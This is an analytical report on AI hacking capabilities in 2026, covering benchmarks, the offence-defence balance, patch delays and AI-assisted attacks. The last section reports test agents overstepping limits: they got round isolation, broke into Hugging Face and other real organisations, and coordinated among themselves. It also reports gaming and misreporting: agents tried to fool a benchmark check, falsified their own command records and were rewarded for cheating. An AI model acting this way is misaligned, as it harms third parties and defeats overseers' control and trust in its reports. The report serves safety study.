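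Zero Energy is a much harder test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls and that its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. They also had the design reviewed for security, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models had to find a route that the designers didn't know about. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra missed a twelfth run because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

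Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fastest time as 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated $50 in computing. It also notes that the test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed every time, the error alone cannot explain Astra's result. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

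Neither Astra model is OpenAI's specialised security model, so the result shows that a company can reach this level of skill without a separate security model. The Astra models may still have had cyber training, because a company can mix security tasks into the training of a general model, as Xiaomi did.

### Models trained for security

OpenAI's specialised model GPT‑6 Cyber, which came out on 5 November 2026, can be compared with these. OpenAI trained it to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) describes it as a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra.

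The result most favourable to cyber training is on Linux, where GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 known flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 166 with the same research tools. But this compares a new specialised model with an older general one, so some of the nearly sixfold increase comes from GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which GPT-6 Cyber is built.

ExploitGym scores help to separate the two changes.

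| Model | Type | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Specialised for security | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Specialised for security, newer general model underneath | 48.5% |

The first score comes from Xiaomi's comparison and the other two from OpenAI via Bot Mutiny, so the conditions may have differed. Specialising GPT-5.6 added 1.8 points, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance. With about 870 tasks and a success rate near 30%, each score has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 870), or about 1.6 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 16.4-point gap between the two specialised models is far too large to be explained by chance.

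On these numbers, a better general model raised the score much more than specialisation did, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6-Cyber was only slightly better than the ordinary model on a related test. OpenAI may also have improved its cyber training between the two generations. Testing GPT-6 Astra alone under the same conditions would show how much that contributed. A score of about 46% would mean that specialisation had again added little, while a score of 35% would mean that cyber training accounted for most of the improvement.

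Specialised training may also help weaker models more, as the large gain in Xiaomi's small-model experiment suggests. A strong general model may already have learned most of what the training teaches.

Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so any difference between their cyber scores reflects their safeguards, not their training. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the model moderately more capable than its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, and found no meaningful change in Anthropic's summary of how it was trained. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on Anthropic's cyber tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of them. Opus 5's weakness at exploits therefore appears in more than one comparison, but the later results do not explain it.

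### A comparison that would settle the question

A laboratory could answer the question by copying one model several times partway through training and varying only the tasks each copy is trained on next.

| Copy | Further practice |
|---|---|
| General | Ordinary coding and reasoning tasks |
| Repair | The same, with some tasks replaced by patching flaws |
| Finding | The same, with some tasks replaced by finding and triggering flaws |
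| Exploit | The same, with some tasks replaced by writing exploits |

Every copy would need the same number of training attempts and the same computing time. Otherwise, the effect of extra practice in general could be mistaken for the effect of security practice. The laboratory should also train each copy more than once, because two runs on identical tasks can produce somewhat different models. It would then test ordinary programming and the finding, exploiting and repairing of vulnerabilities separately, on private tasks that none of the copies had seen. Copies may refuse or stop early on tasks they could complete, so the laboratory should switch off the safeguards, allow plenty of time and prompt any copy that stops early to continue.

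If the general copy did as well as the exploit copy at everything, leaving out cyber training would be nearly useless as a safeguard. If the general copy found flaws just as well but rarely completed an exploit, a company could withhold exploit practice without hurting defenders much. The worst result for Anthropic's stated approach would be a repair copy that exploited flaws as well as the exploit copy did, because a company could then not teach defensive skills without also teaching attack.

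The laboratory should finish by training the general copy on exploit tasks and counting how many it needs to catch up. If it needs only a thousand or so, withholding those tasks would do little to stop a thief who has the model's parameters and some computing power. Withholding them could still stop ordinary users, who cannot retrain the model.

The experiment would work best on a model of middling ability. Copies of a weak model would fail nearly all the exploit tasks, leaving their scores too close to zero to compare. Copies of a very strong model could reach the maximum score on finding vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may have done on OSS-Fuzz. Based on what Xiaomi paid for reinforcement learning on its two models, four full runs would cost between $3.6 million and $10.4 million, before any repeats. Starting the copies late in training would reduce the cost. The experiment would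 not measure how much the models had learned from security writing on the web, since all four copies would have been trained on it. To test that, a laboratory would have to remove the writing from the training data and repeat pretraining, which would cost far more.

Anthropic could provide a weaker answer with less effort, using records it presumably has. It could list the tasks Mythos Preview practised between its early version and the April one, and publish cyber and general coding scores for the versions in between. If exploit skill rose in step with coding skill during periods without security tasks, the company's account would be much easier to believe.

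## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers and defenders can both use a model that is good at hacking, whether its skill comes from cyber training or from general progress. If defenders gain more, spreading the skill makes software safer. If attackers gain more, each stronger model does harm until defences catch up, so restricting access to it for a few months does more good.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

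The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Military scholars developed the idea, often measuring the balance by how much an attacker must spend to beat a defender who spends a given amount. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance changes when both sides spend more. One of their two main cases is the search for unknown software flaws. They count better search tools as extra spending, so their analysis also applies to AI.

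In their model, an attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker spends A units and the defender spends D, with neither spending more than N. If they search independently, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender misses. The table below applies the formula to a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort. The last column is an addition to the model.

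| Effort on each side | Share the defender misses | Zero-days for the attacker | Usable flaws if the defender fixes only 12% of its finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 8.8 |

At low levels of effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both sides gives the attacker more zero-days. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, more searching by both sides reduces the attacker's total. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. The attacker also needs more effort to find each zero-day as the defender searches more. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs two units of effort against a defender who uses five, but ten units against a defender who uses nine.

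In the last column, a flaw no longer becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. By November 2026, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If defenders fix only that share, the attacker's total keeps growing however hard both sides search. The total starts falling before the search is complete only if defenders fix more than half of what they find. The 12% should rise as maintainers work through their reports, so the column describes a bad transition period, not the expected long-run outcome.

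The number of flaws in the model is also fixed, whereas in real software programmers keep adding new ones and better AI models find old ones that nobody could find before. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, fears that each generation of AI models could turn up hundreds more flaws in the same basic software, according to *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026). If he is right, the defender may never get near the bottom of the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

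On the other hand, attackers and defenders who use similar models may find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis of Anthropic's public list of findings, provides some evidence of overlap. Garrity identified 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. But those other finders were presumably mostly defenders, and nobody has a comparable list of what attackers have found.

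*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a more practical problem with theories that compare what each side gets for its investment, which is that many organisations invest very little in security. An attacker who makes some effort will beat a defender who makes none, regardless of which side would have the advantage if both made a serious effort.

### What each side has in its favour

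An attacker needs only one serious flaw, while a defender who wants guaranteed security has to find and fix every one. But a break-in usually takes several steps, and the defender can detect the intruder at any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update to an international review of AI risks, makes both points and says it is unclear which will matter more.

Attackers can also automate their work more freely than defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why in September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An exploit either works or does not, and software handles such a clear signal well, but defensive work often has no clear sign of success. For the same reason, a crash is easier to score than a repair in reinforcement learning.

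Mistakes also tend to do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose attempt fails can usually try again, but a defender acts on systems that people are using. A bad patch or firewall rule can shut down a hospital just as an intruder can, so someone has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Criminals can use an AI tool without first checking that it is reliable. Defenders in critical sectors need such checks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they lack standard ways to judge whether a tool is reliable enough to use.

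Defenders' main advantage is control over the system. They can install monitoring, change the network, and decide what counts as normal behaviour, whereas an outsider has to work out what they have done. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's annual report cites these powers in predicting that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", but says defenders must invest to realise it. The NCSC's two positions are compatible, since Chismon was describing what each side can safely automate now and the annual report was describing what defenders could achieve.

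AI can also help defenders with work other than patching. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped the staff of a bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes hacking competitions in which teams of AI agents had to attack their opponents' systems while protecting an identical system of their own. Attack had no significant advantage over defence, whether a successful defence meant only patching a flaw without breaking the service or also keeping opponents out. This is evidence against the idea that AI is naturally better at attack. However, both teams start at the same moment with the same tools, and each has someone ready to install a patch immediately, conditions that few hospitals or town councils share.

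### The race to install a patch

An example shows how much installing a patch matters. Suppose nobody has exploited the caption flaw in the photo library when its makers publish a patch on day 0. Attackers compare the old and new code that day and start writing an exploit.

longest exposure = days to install the patch everywhere − days to write an exploit

No machine is exposed if all users install the patch before the exploit is ready. If users need 20 days to install the patch and the exploit takes 30 days to write, every machine is patched ten days before the exploit is ready. If a model writes the exploit in one day, some machines stay exposed for up to 19 days.

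Most machines are not the last to get the patch, so the longest exposure overstates the average. Suppose that 1,000 machines receive it at a steady rate over the installation period. The total exposure, in machine-days, is then

1,000 × (I − E)² / (2 × I)

where I is the number of days to install the patch everywhere and E is the number of days to write the exploit, as long as I is larger than E.

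| Situation | Installation | Exploit | Longest exposure | Total machine-days (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow exploit | 20 days | 30 days | None | 0 |
| Fast exploit | 20 days | 1 day | 19 days | 9,030 |
| Exploit within an hour | 20 days | 1 hour | Almost 20 days | 9,960 |
| Installation twice as fast | 10 days | 1 day | 9 days | 4,050 |
| Automatic updates | 2 days | 1 day | 1 day | 250 |
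| Exploit delayed to day 5 | 20 days | 5 days | 15 days | 5,630 |
| Only 100 of the machines reachable by attackers | 20 days | 1 day | 19 days | 900 |

Cutting the time to write an exploit from 30 days to one day greatly increases the total in this example, but cutting it from one day to one hour adds only about 10%. Attackers who can already write an exploit in a day gain little by working faster against users this slow to install updates, so defenders gain much more from speeding up installation. Automatic updates cut the total by 97%. Taking nine in ten machines off the open internet cuts it by 90%, even if no one installs updates sooner.

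In this example, restricting models works by keeping E high. That is valuable while it lasts, but an open-weight model can already turn browser fixes into exploits for about $1,000 each. If a hospital takes two years to install a patch, delaying the exploit from day 1 to day 5 hardly changes the result.

The example covers only one patch. If AI helps defenders find ten times as many flaws, an organisation that handles each patch separately has ten times as much exposure to manage. A patch can even make such an organisation less safe by drawing attention to a flaw that attackers might never have found. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who claimed that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws defenders find, in which case much defensive searching achieves little. Now that attackers can run capable models too, rediscovery is probably more likely, so defenders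 gain more by finding flaws first.

The calculation also leaves out zero-days, where only finding the flaw first, limiting access to the machine, or detecting the intruder can help.

### How quickly repairs arrive

In April 2026, maintainers had patched less than 1% of Anthropic's findings. They have patched many more since then, but they are falling further behind. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about three patches a day, so the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

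At three patches a day, the backlog would take close to four years to clear, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The task is probably smaller than that, because some of the reports are wrong and maintainers will decide some real flaws aren't worth fixing. Maintainers also seem to fix serious flaws first. Anthropic estimated in May that they had patched 75 of 530 flaws rated high or critical (14%), compared with about 2% of the rest.

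Anthropic also reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. According to Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports by November, or 71% of the total. Most of the delay therefore comes after the maintainer has read the report, when somebody has to design, test and release the fix.

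Flaws also wait before maintainers hear about them, because most of Anthropic's candidate flaws are still waiting for review. An attacker who independently finds a flaw during that wait can use it just as well as one that nobody has reported.

Automated systems do much better when no maintainer has to approve their work. In a US government contest, AI systems found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, or about four in five of those they found. That share would be well above the half at which defenders start to win in the adapted model. But the patches had to satisfy a contest rather than a maintainer, and many AI-written patches that pass automatic checks are wrong. Human review slows real repair but is also needed to make it safe.

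Large companies fix vulnerabilities faster and in greater numbers. The Linux project, which has many paid contributors, patched more than 1,000 in one month in the autumn, and major technology suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update. The NCSC had earlier warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reported.

A released patch protects users only once it is installed. Tenable (2026), a security company, cites Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, which found that organisations fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use. The number of flaws on the list that needed patching had also grown by nearly 50% in 2025, before the wave of AI discoveries began.

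The NCSC finds that even hackers linked to governments often get in through flaws that have long had a patch. So many organisations take months or years to install patches, rather than the 20 days in the example, and attackers did not need AI to exploit that delay.

### Attacks in which people used AI

AI companies can have the most direct evidence of AI-assisted attacks, because they can read what an attacker asked their models to do. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. That November it reported a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and people made a few important decisions. Some of the passwords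 listed as stolen in the model's output did not work.

Such records show that AI took part and roughly what it did. But they cover only attackers who use a monitored service, since an attacker running an open-weight model leaves no record with the model's developer. They also come from companies that choose which cases to publish.

Investigators can sometimes recognise AI use from the tools an attacker leaves behind or the way an intrusion unfolds. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers combined agent programs originally designed for authorised security tests with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The most common program was Artex, which attackers reportedly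 used to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

Attacks increased in volume and speed, but the methods were mostly familiar. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker would lack. The programs search exhaustively, adjust immediately when an attempt fails and cost little to run. They can now find a forgotten key to an online service in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC had predicted this pattern in an earlier assessment, which concluded that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without security updates.

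The programs are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily. This noise makes the NCSC's attribution to AI more believable, but it also means the NCSC's evidence is weakest for careful attackers who hide their use of AI. The NCSC warns that future programs may be stealthier.

Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true, because attackers may have been using AI mostly to find old mistakes, such as exposed keys, rather than to exploit the newly discovered flaws. The evidence may also have changed during November.

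Japan has a more precise count but weaker evidence about the cause. According to *Double Trouble*, a November 2026 article from Nippon.com, the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. A single break-in at a supplier can produce many reports from its customers. Many of the breaches are suspected to involve AI.

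According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning is good evidence that investigators have seen such attacks, but it does not show how many succeeded or how many would have happened without AI.

Some security companies also say they lack the capacity to handle a rise in attacks, which they attribute to AI, though not all firms agree (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*). These companies see incidents first-hand, but they also have services to sell, and a staff shortage could lead them to turn clients away even if attacks had grown only modestly.

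The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said in February that AI was making attacks faster and larger, with documented use in stealing passwords, scanning for weak systems and attacking software suppliers. But it cautioned that AI's exact effect on the frequency of attacks was unknown, and that some of the apparent increase could come from better detection. This caution also applies to the autumn's figures, although better detection alone seems unlikely to explain an eightfold jump like Japan's within a few months.

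### What the exploitation data show up to June

The best long-term figures come from VulnCheck, which records when it first sees evidence that attackers have used a published flaw. It counted 884 such flaws in 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*) and 495 in the first half of 2026 (VulnCheck, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*). The 2026 figure is about 12% higher than the average half-year in 2025.

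| Time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 days to 1 year | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| More than 2 years | 25.8% | 18.6% |

The share of flaws that attackers used by the day of publication fell, so the figures show no sign of a large increase in AI-discovered zero-days. The 2026 share is close to the 23.6% that VulnCheck found in 2024. But the share that attackers first used within the following month rose by more than half. During that month, defenders try to patch flaws before attackers can write exploits for them, so faster exploit writing would produce this change. Other explanations are possible, because the second column covers only six months and attackers may have chosen different targets.

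Almost a fifth of the flaws in the 2026 count had been public for more than two years when VulnCheck first saw an attacker use them. Attackers evidently still expect to find machines missing patches that old.

The number of published flaws has grown much faster than the number that attackers use. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found that attackers had used 1.4% of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. They had used 1.3% of the flaws found with AI tools (14 of 1,061), so the flaws that AI finds for defenders seem about as attractive to attackers as any others. These numbers leave out flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

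Exploitation was already increasing before Mythos Preview existed. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 high- and critical-severity flaws that attackers used in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Any estimate of the 2026 models' effect has to account for this increase.

These figures all end by June 2026, before capable open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 appeared and before the NCSC's marked rise began. They are reasonable evidence that giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders did not cause an immediate disaster, but they cannot show what happened once attackers had similar tools.

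### A temporary advantage for attackers

Many security experts expect attackers to gain first and defenders later. Carlini and colleagues also raise this possibility. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, predicted in March 2026 "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". Stamos expected at least two to three years of upheaval.

The theory supports this view if defenders learn to repair flaws as fast as they find them. Finding flaws now takes little effort. Repairing them still depends on people who are in short supply, though tools and money can reduce that shortage over time. The first part of the prediction has also held up well. Stamos thought that AI might write sophisticated exploits on demand in six months or a year, and Anthropic presented Mythos Preview eleven days after Otto's article appeared.

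That speed is also a reason to doubt the second part, because the people who forecast when defenders would recover had underestimated how quickly attacks would improve. Mandia has long experience, but he also has a commercial interest in the warning because his current company builds AI agents that break into networks. None of the evidence so far shows defenders catching up across open-source software, where the backlog of unpatched flaws is growing.

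### A lasting advantage

Attackers' advantage could last if the obstacles to defence are mainly organisational. A model can write a patch in minutes, but a hospital must still decide whether to take its image archive offline during working hours to install it. Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. If that is right, better models will keep speeding up attackers more than defenders.

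Attackers can also choose their victims. Even if most organisations patch within a day, a criminal with a cheap agent can search the whole internet for those that do not. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is most convincing about these slower organisations. Average security could improve while the slowest tenth of organisations to patch become much easier to attack.

Existing software may also be hard to fix. Stamos thinks it possible that no code in older programming languages, which rely on programmers to avoid memory errors, is safe against sufficiently capable models. Fixing this would require rebuilding the basic software that everything runs on, which he says nobody is doing. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that AI coding assistants may introduce new flaws into widely used programs.

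Still, organisational obstacles can ease when delay becomes more harmful. Browsers, for example, once relied on users to install updates but now mostly update themselves. Chismon does not claim that the imbalance is permanent. The NCSC is spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of defensive AI agents, though Chismon accepts that nobody yet knows how to make such agents safe enough to act alone.

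### Little change for well-run organisations

The third possibility is that AI mainly helps attackers against organisations that neglect basic security. The NCSC says standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen in the autumn's attacks. That practice includes installing updates promptly, protecting accounts with more than a password, and keeping logs that reveal an intruder. Measures like these help even against an unknown flaw, because they limit what an attacker can do after getting in.

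This reading best fits the attacks observed up to November. Attackers were using AI to find large numbers of familiar mistakes, and an organisation that had not made those mistakes was at much less risk. However, "nearly everything it has seen" covers only the attacks that investigators recognised, which probably over-represent easily detected tools.

The reading looks less reliable as a prediction. In the Zero Energy tests, which the NCSC responded to on 1 December, OpenAI's Astra models took over a hardened network. This suggests that careful configuration alone may not be enough once attackers have models of this quality. The tests do not show that good monitoring would fail, because no security team was watching the network.

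The NCSC's own advice has become stricter. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. A hospital that met the previous standard by patching within two weeks would now fall short of good practice. If the standard keeps rising, the claim of "little change for organisations with good practice" could remain true but apply to fewer and fewer organisations.

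Attackers appear to have gained an advantage over organisations that are slow to fix known weaknesses, probably since September 2026. There is little sign yet of a comparable gain against organisations that patch quickly and monitor their networks. It is unclear how long the advantage will last, because it is only about three months old.

### Data that would tell the readings apart

| Measurement | If the advantage is temporary | If it lasts | If good practice is enough |
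|---|---|---|---|
| Successful breaches per 1,000 organisations | Rise, then fall | Rise and stay high | Rise only among organisations with poor practice |
| Serious flaws each new model finds in the same code | Fewer each time | About as many each time | Either |
| Time from a patch's release to its installation | Falls towards the time needed to write an exploit | Stays much longer | Already short in organisations that avoid breaches |
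| How intruders first got in | New flaws become less common | New flaws remain common | Mostly old flaws and stolen passwords |

The most useful of these would be a count of successful breaches, grouped by how quickly the affected organisations patch. Japan's 830 reports do not show whether any rise was limited to neglected systems. Insurers and regulators could collect this data, since both already ask organisations about their security and hear about many of their breaches. They would need to keep the reporting rules the same from year to year, because a change in the rules could look like a change in attacks.

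Anthropic could supply the second measurement by running each new model on the same unchanged versions of a set of old programs, with the same budget, and publishing how many serious flaws it finds that earlier models missed. A steady decline in that number would suggest that defenders are approaching the bottom of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table. The versions must stay unchanged so that newly written flaws don't hide the decline, and flaws in new code would need a separate count.

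To measure AI's part in the rise, investigators would have to record the evidence for its use in every case, including cases where they looked and found none. They could sort the evidence into simple categories: records from the model's provider, traces of a known AI attack program, or only an impression that the attacker moved too fast to be human. VulnCheck's figures for the second half of 2026 will be the first in its series to cover the months after GLM-5.3's release. If AI has shortened the time attackers take to exploit newly patched flaws, the share of flaws first exploited within a month of publication should rise again.

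## Whether laboratories can test capable models without causing harm

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic carried out some of the AI-driven intrusions of 2026 without anyone ordering them to. These intrusions happened while the companies or a government institute were testing how well the models could hack. Limits on who may use a model do not reduce this risk, because it arises during testing, often before release.

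A company tests a model's hacking skill partly to decide which safeguards the model needs, so it has to run the test with the safeguards off. Claude Opus 4.8 scored very low on CyberGym with its safeguards on, and the company could learn almost nothing from that score about what someone who stole the model could do with it. Testers also allow plenty of computing time, because a model that stops early looks weaker than it is.

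Training and testing both favour persistence, because a model that tries another approach after failing earns a reward more often than one that gives up. The approach that succeeds is sometimes one its developers never intended. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that testers also run cyber evaluations many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour has a good chance of appearing.

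### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran the exploit benchmark ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the research model partly to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test launched tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI intended each to work alone, without internet access. Some agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face.

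| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | During training, an OpenAI team sees an agent exchange messages without permission and finds cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, staff trace unusual activity to an ExploitGym run and decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system and repairs it; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
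| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links them to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that it had gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But OpenAI's internal alert concerned its own network and came six days after Hugging Face had shut the intruders out. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether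 its own data was affected.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The agents also got into accounts on four other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, and it accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signs should have triggered a response sooner. It says the leaders handling the July response did not know that agents were messaging one another, although responders had traced those messages on 27 June.

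### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI first said the models broke in to get the test's solutions. A fuller account comes partly from two researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

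Many of these agents could already produce the flag for their task by a shortcut. But they had read the benchmark's paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and received the same score.

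Impossible tasks played a large part in starting this. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Each unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. OpenAI names persistence on such tasks as one of four causes, along with reward hacking, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on goals from one another. In one case, an agent wrote that it should not harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission.

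Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in quickly, though a few agents refused. METR also found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified part of their own command records. These falsifications were small trials aimed at the automatic scorer, and there was no sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. The falsifications are still a problem for investigators because they depend on the same records.

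### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic confirmed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. This happened in six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests.

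Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm when it mistook a real company for a fictional one of the same name and reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, one of them at a security company, and used what it collected to go further into that company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded the target was real. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

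The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

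| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later search | AISI's general security monitoring |
| Time until the tester told those affected | 9 days after the break-in began | About three months for the April cases, longer for January's | Within 10 days for GitHub, the site hosting the project |

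### A failure of isolation or of training

Anthropic at first read its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the test's set-up than in the model. Much supports this reading. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if Irregular's tests had been sealed off as planned. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding systems can be more than 100 times lower when they run with the instructions and software that its customers get.

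Isolation is a less convincing solution in OpenAI's case, because the agents were already isolated and got out by using previously unknown flaws. A laboratory that tests whether a model can find unknown flaws has to contain it with software that probably has such flaws itself. Several independent barriers would help, since the agents would have to get through all of them, but the same barriers become less reliable as models get stronger. No barrier failed at AISI, which had given its agents internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone.

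The other explanation is that training taught the models to behave this way. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that probing of forbidden systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. Some of this conduct had earned rewards. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score.

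As an experiment, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several models that Anthropic sells went nearly as far. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such conduct, but these environments made up a much larger share of the experiment than they do of ordinary training. When Anthropic checked all its environments in the spring, it flagged just over 10% as faulty.

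Anthropic has since withdrawn its strongest claims for the first reading. It had taken Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation as a sign of what the model believed. Its researchers then reran the model from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference until the proof was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as grounds for optimism, but that decision may have been luck, because the model carried on in most reruns.

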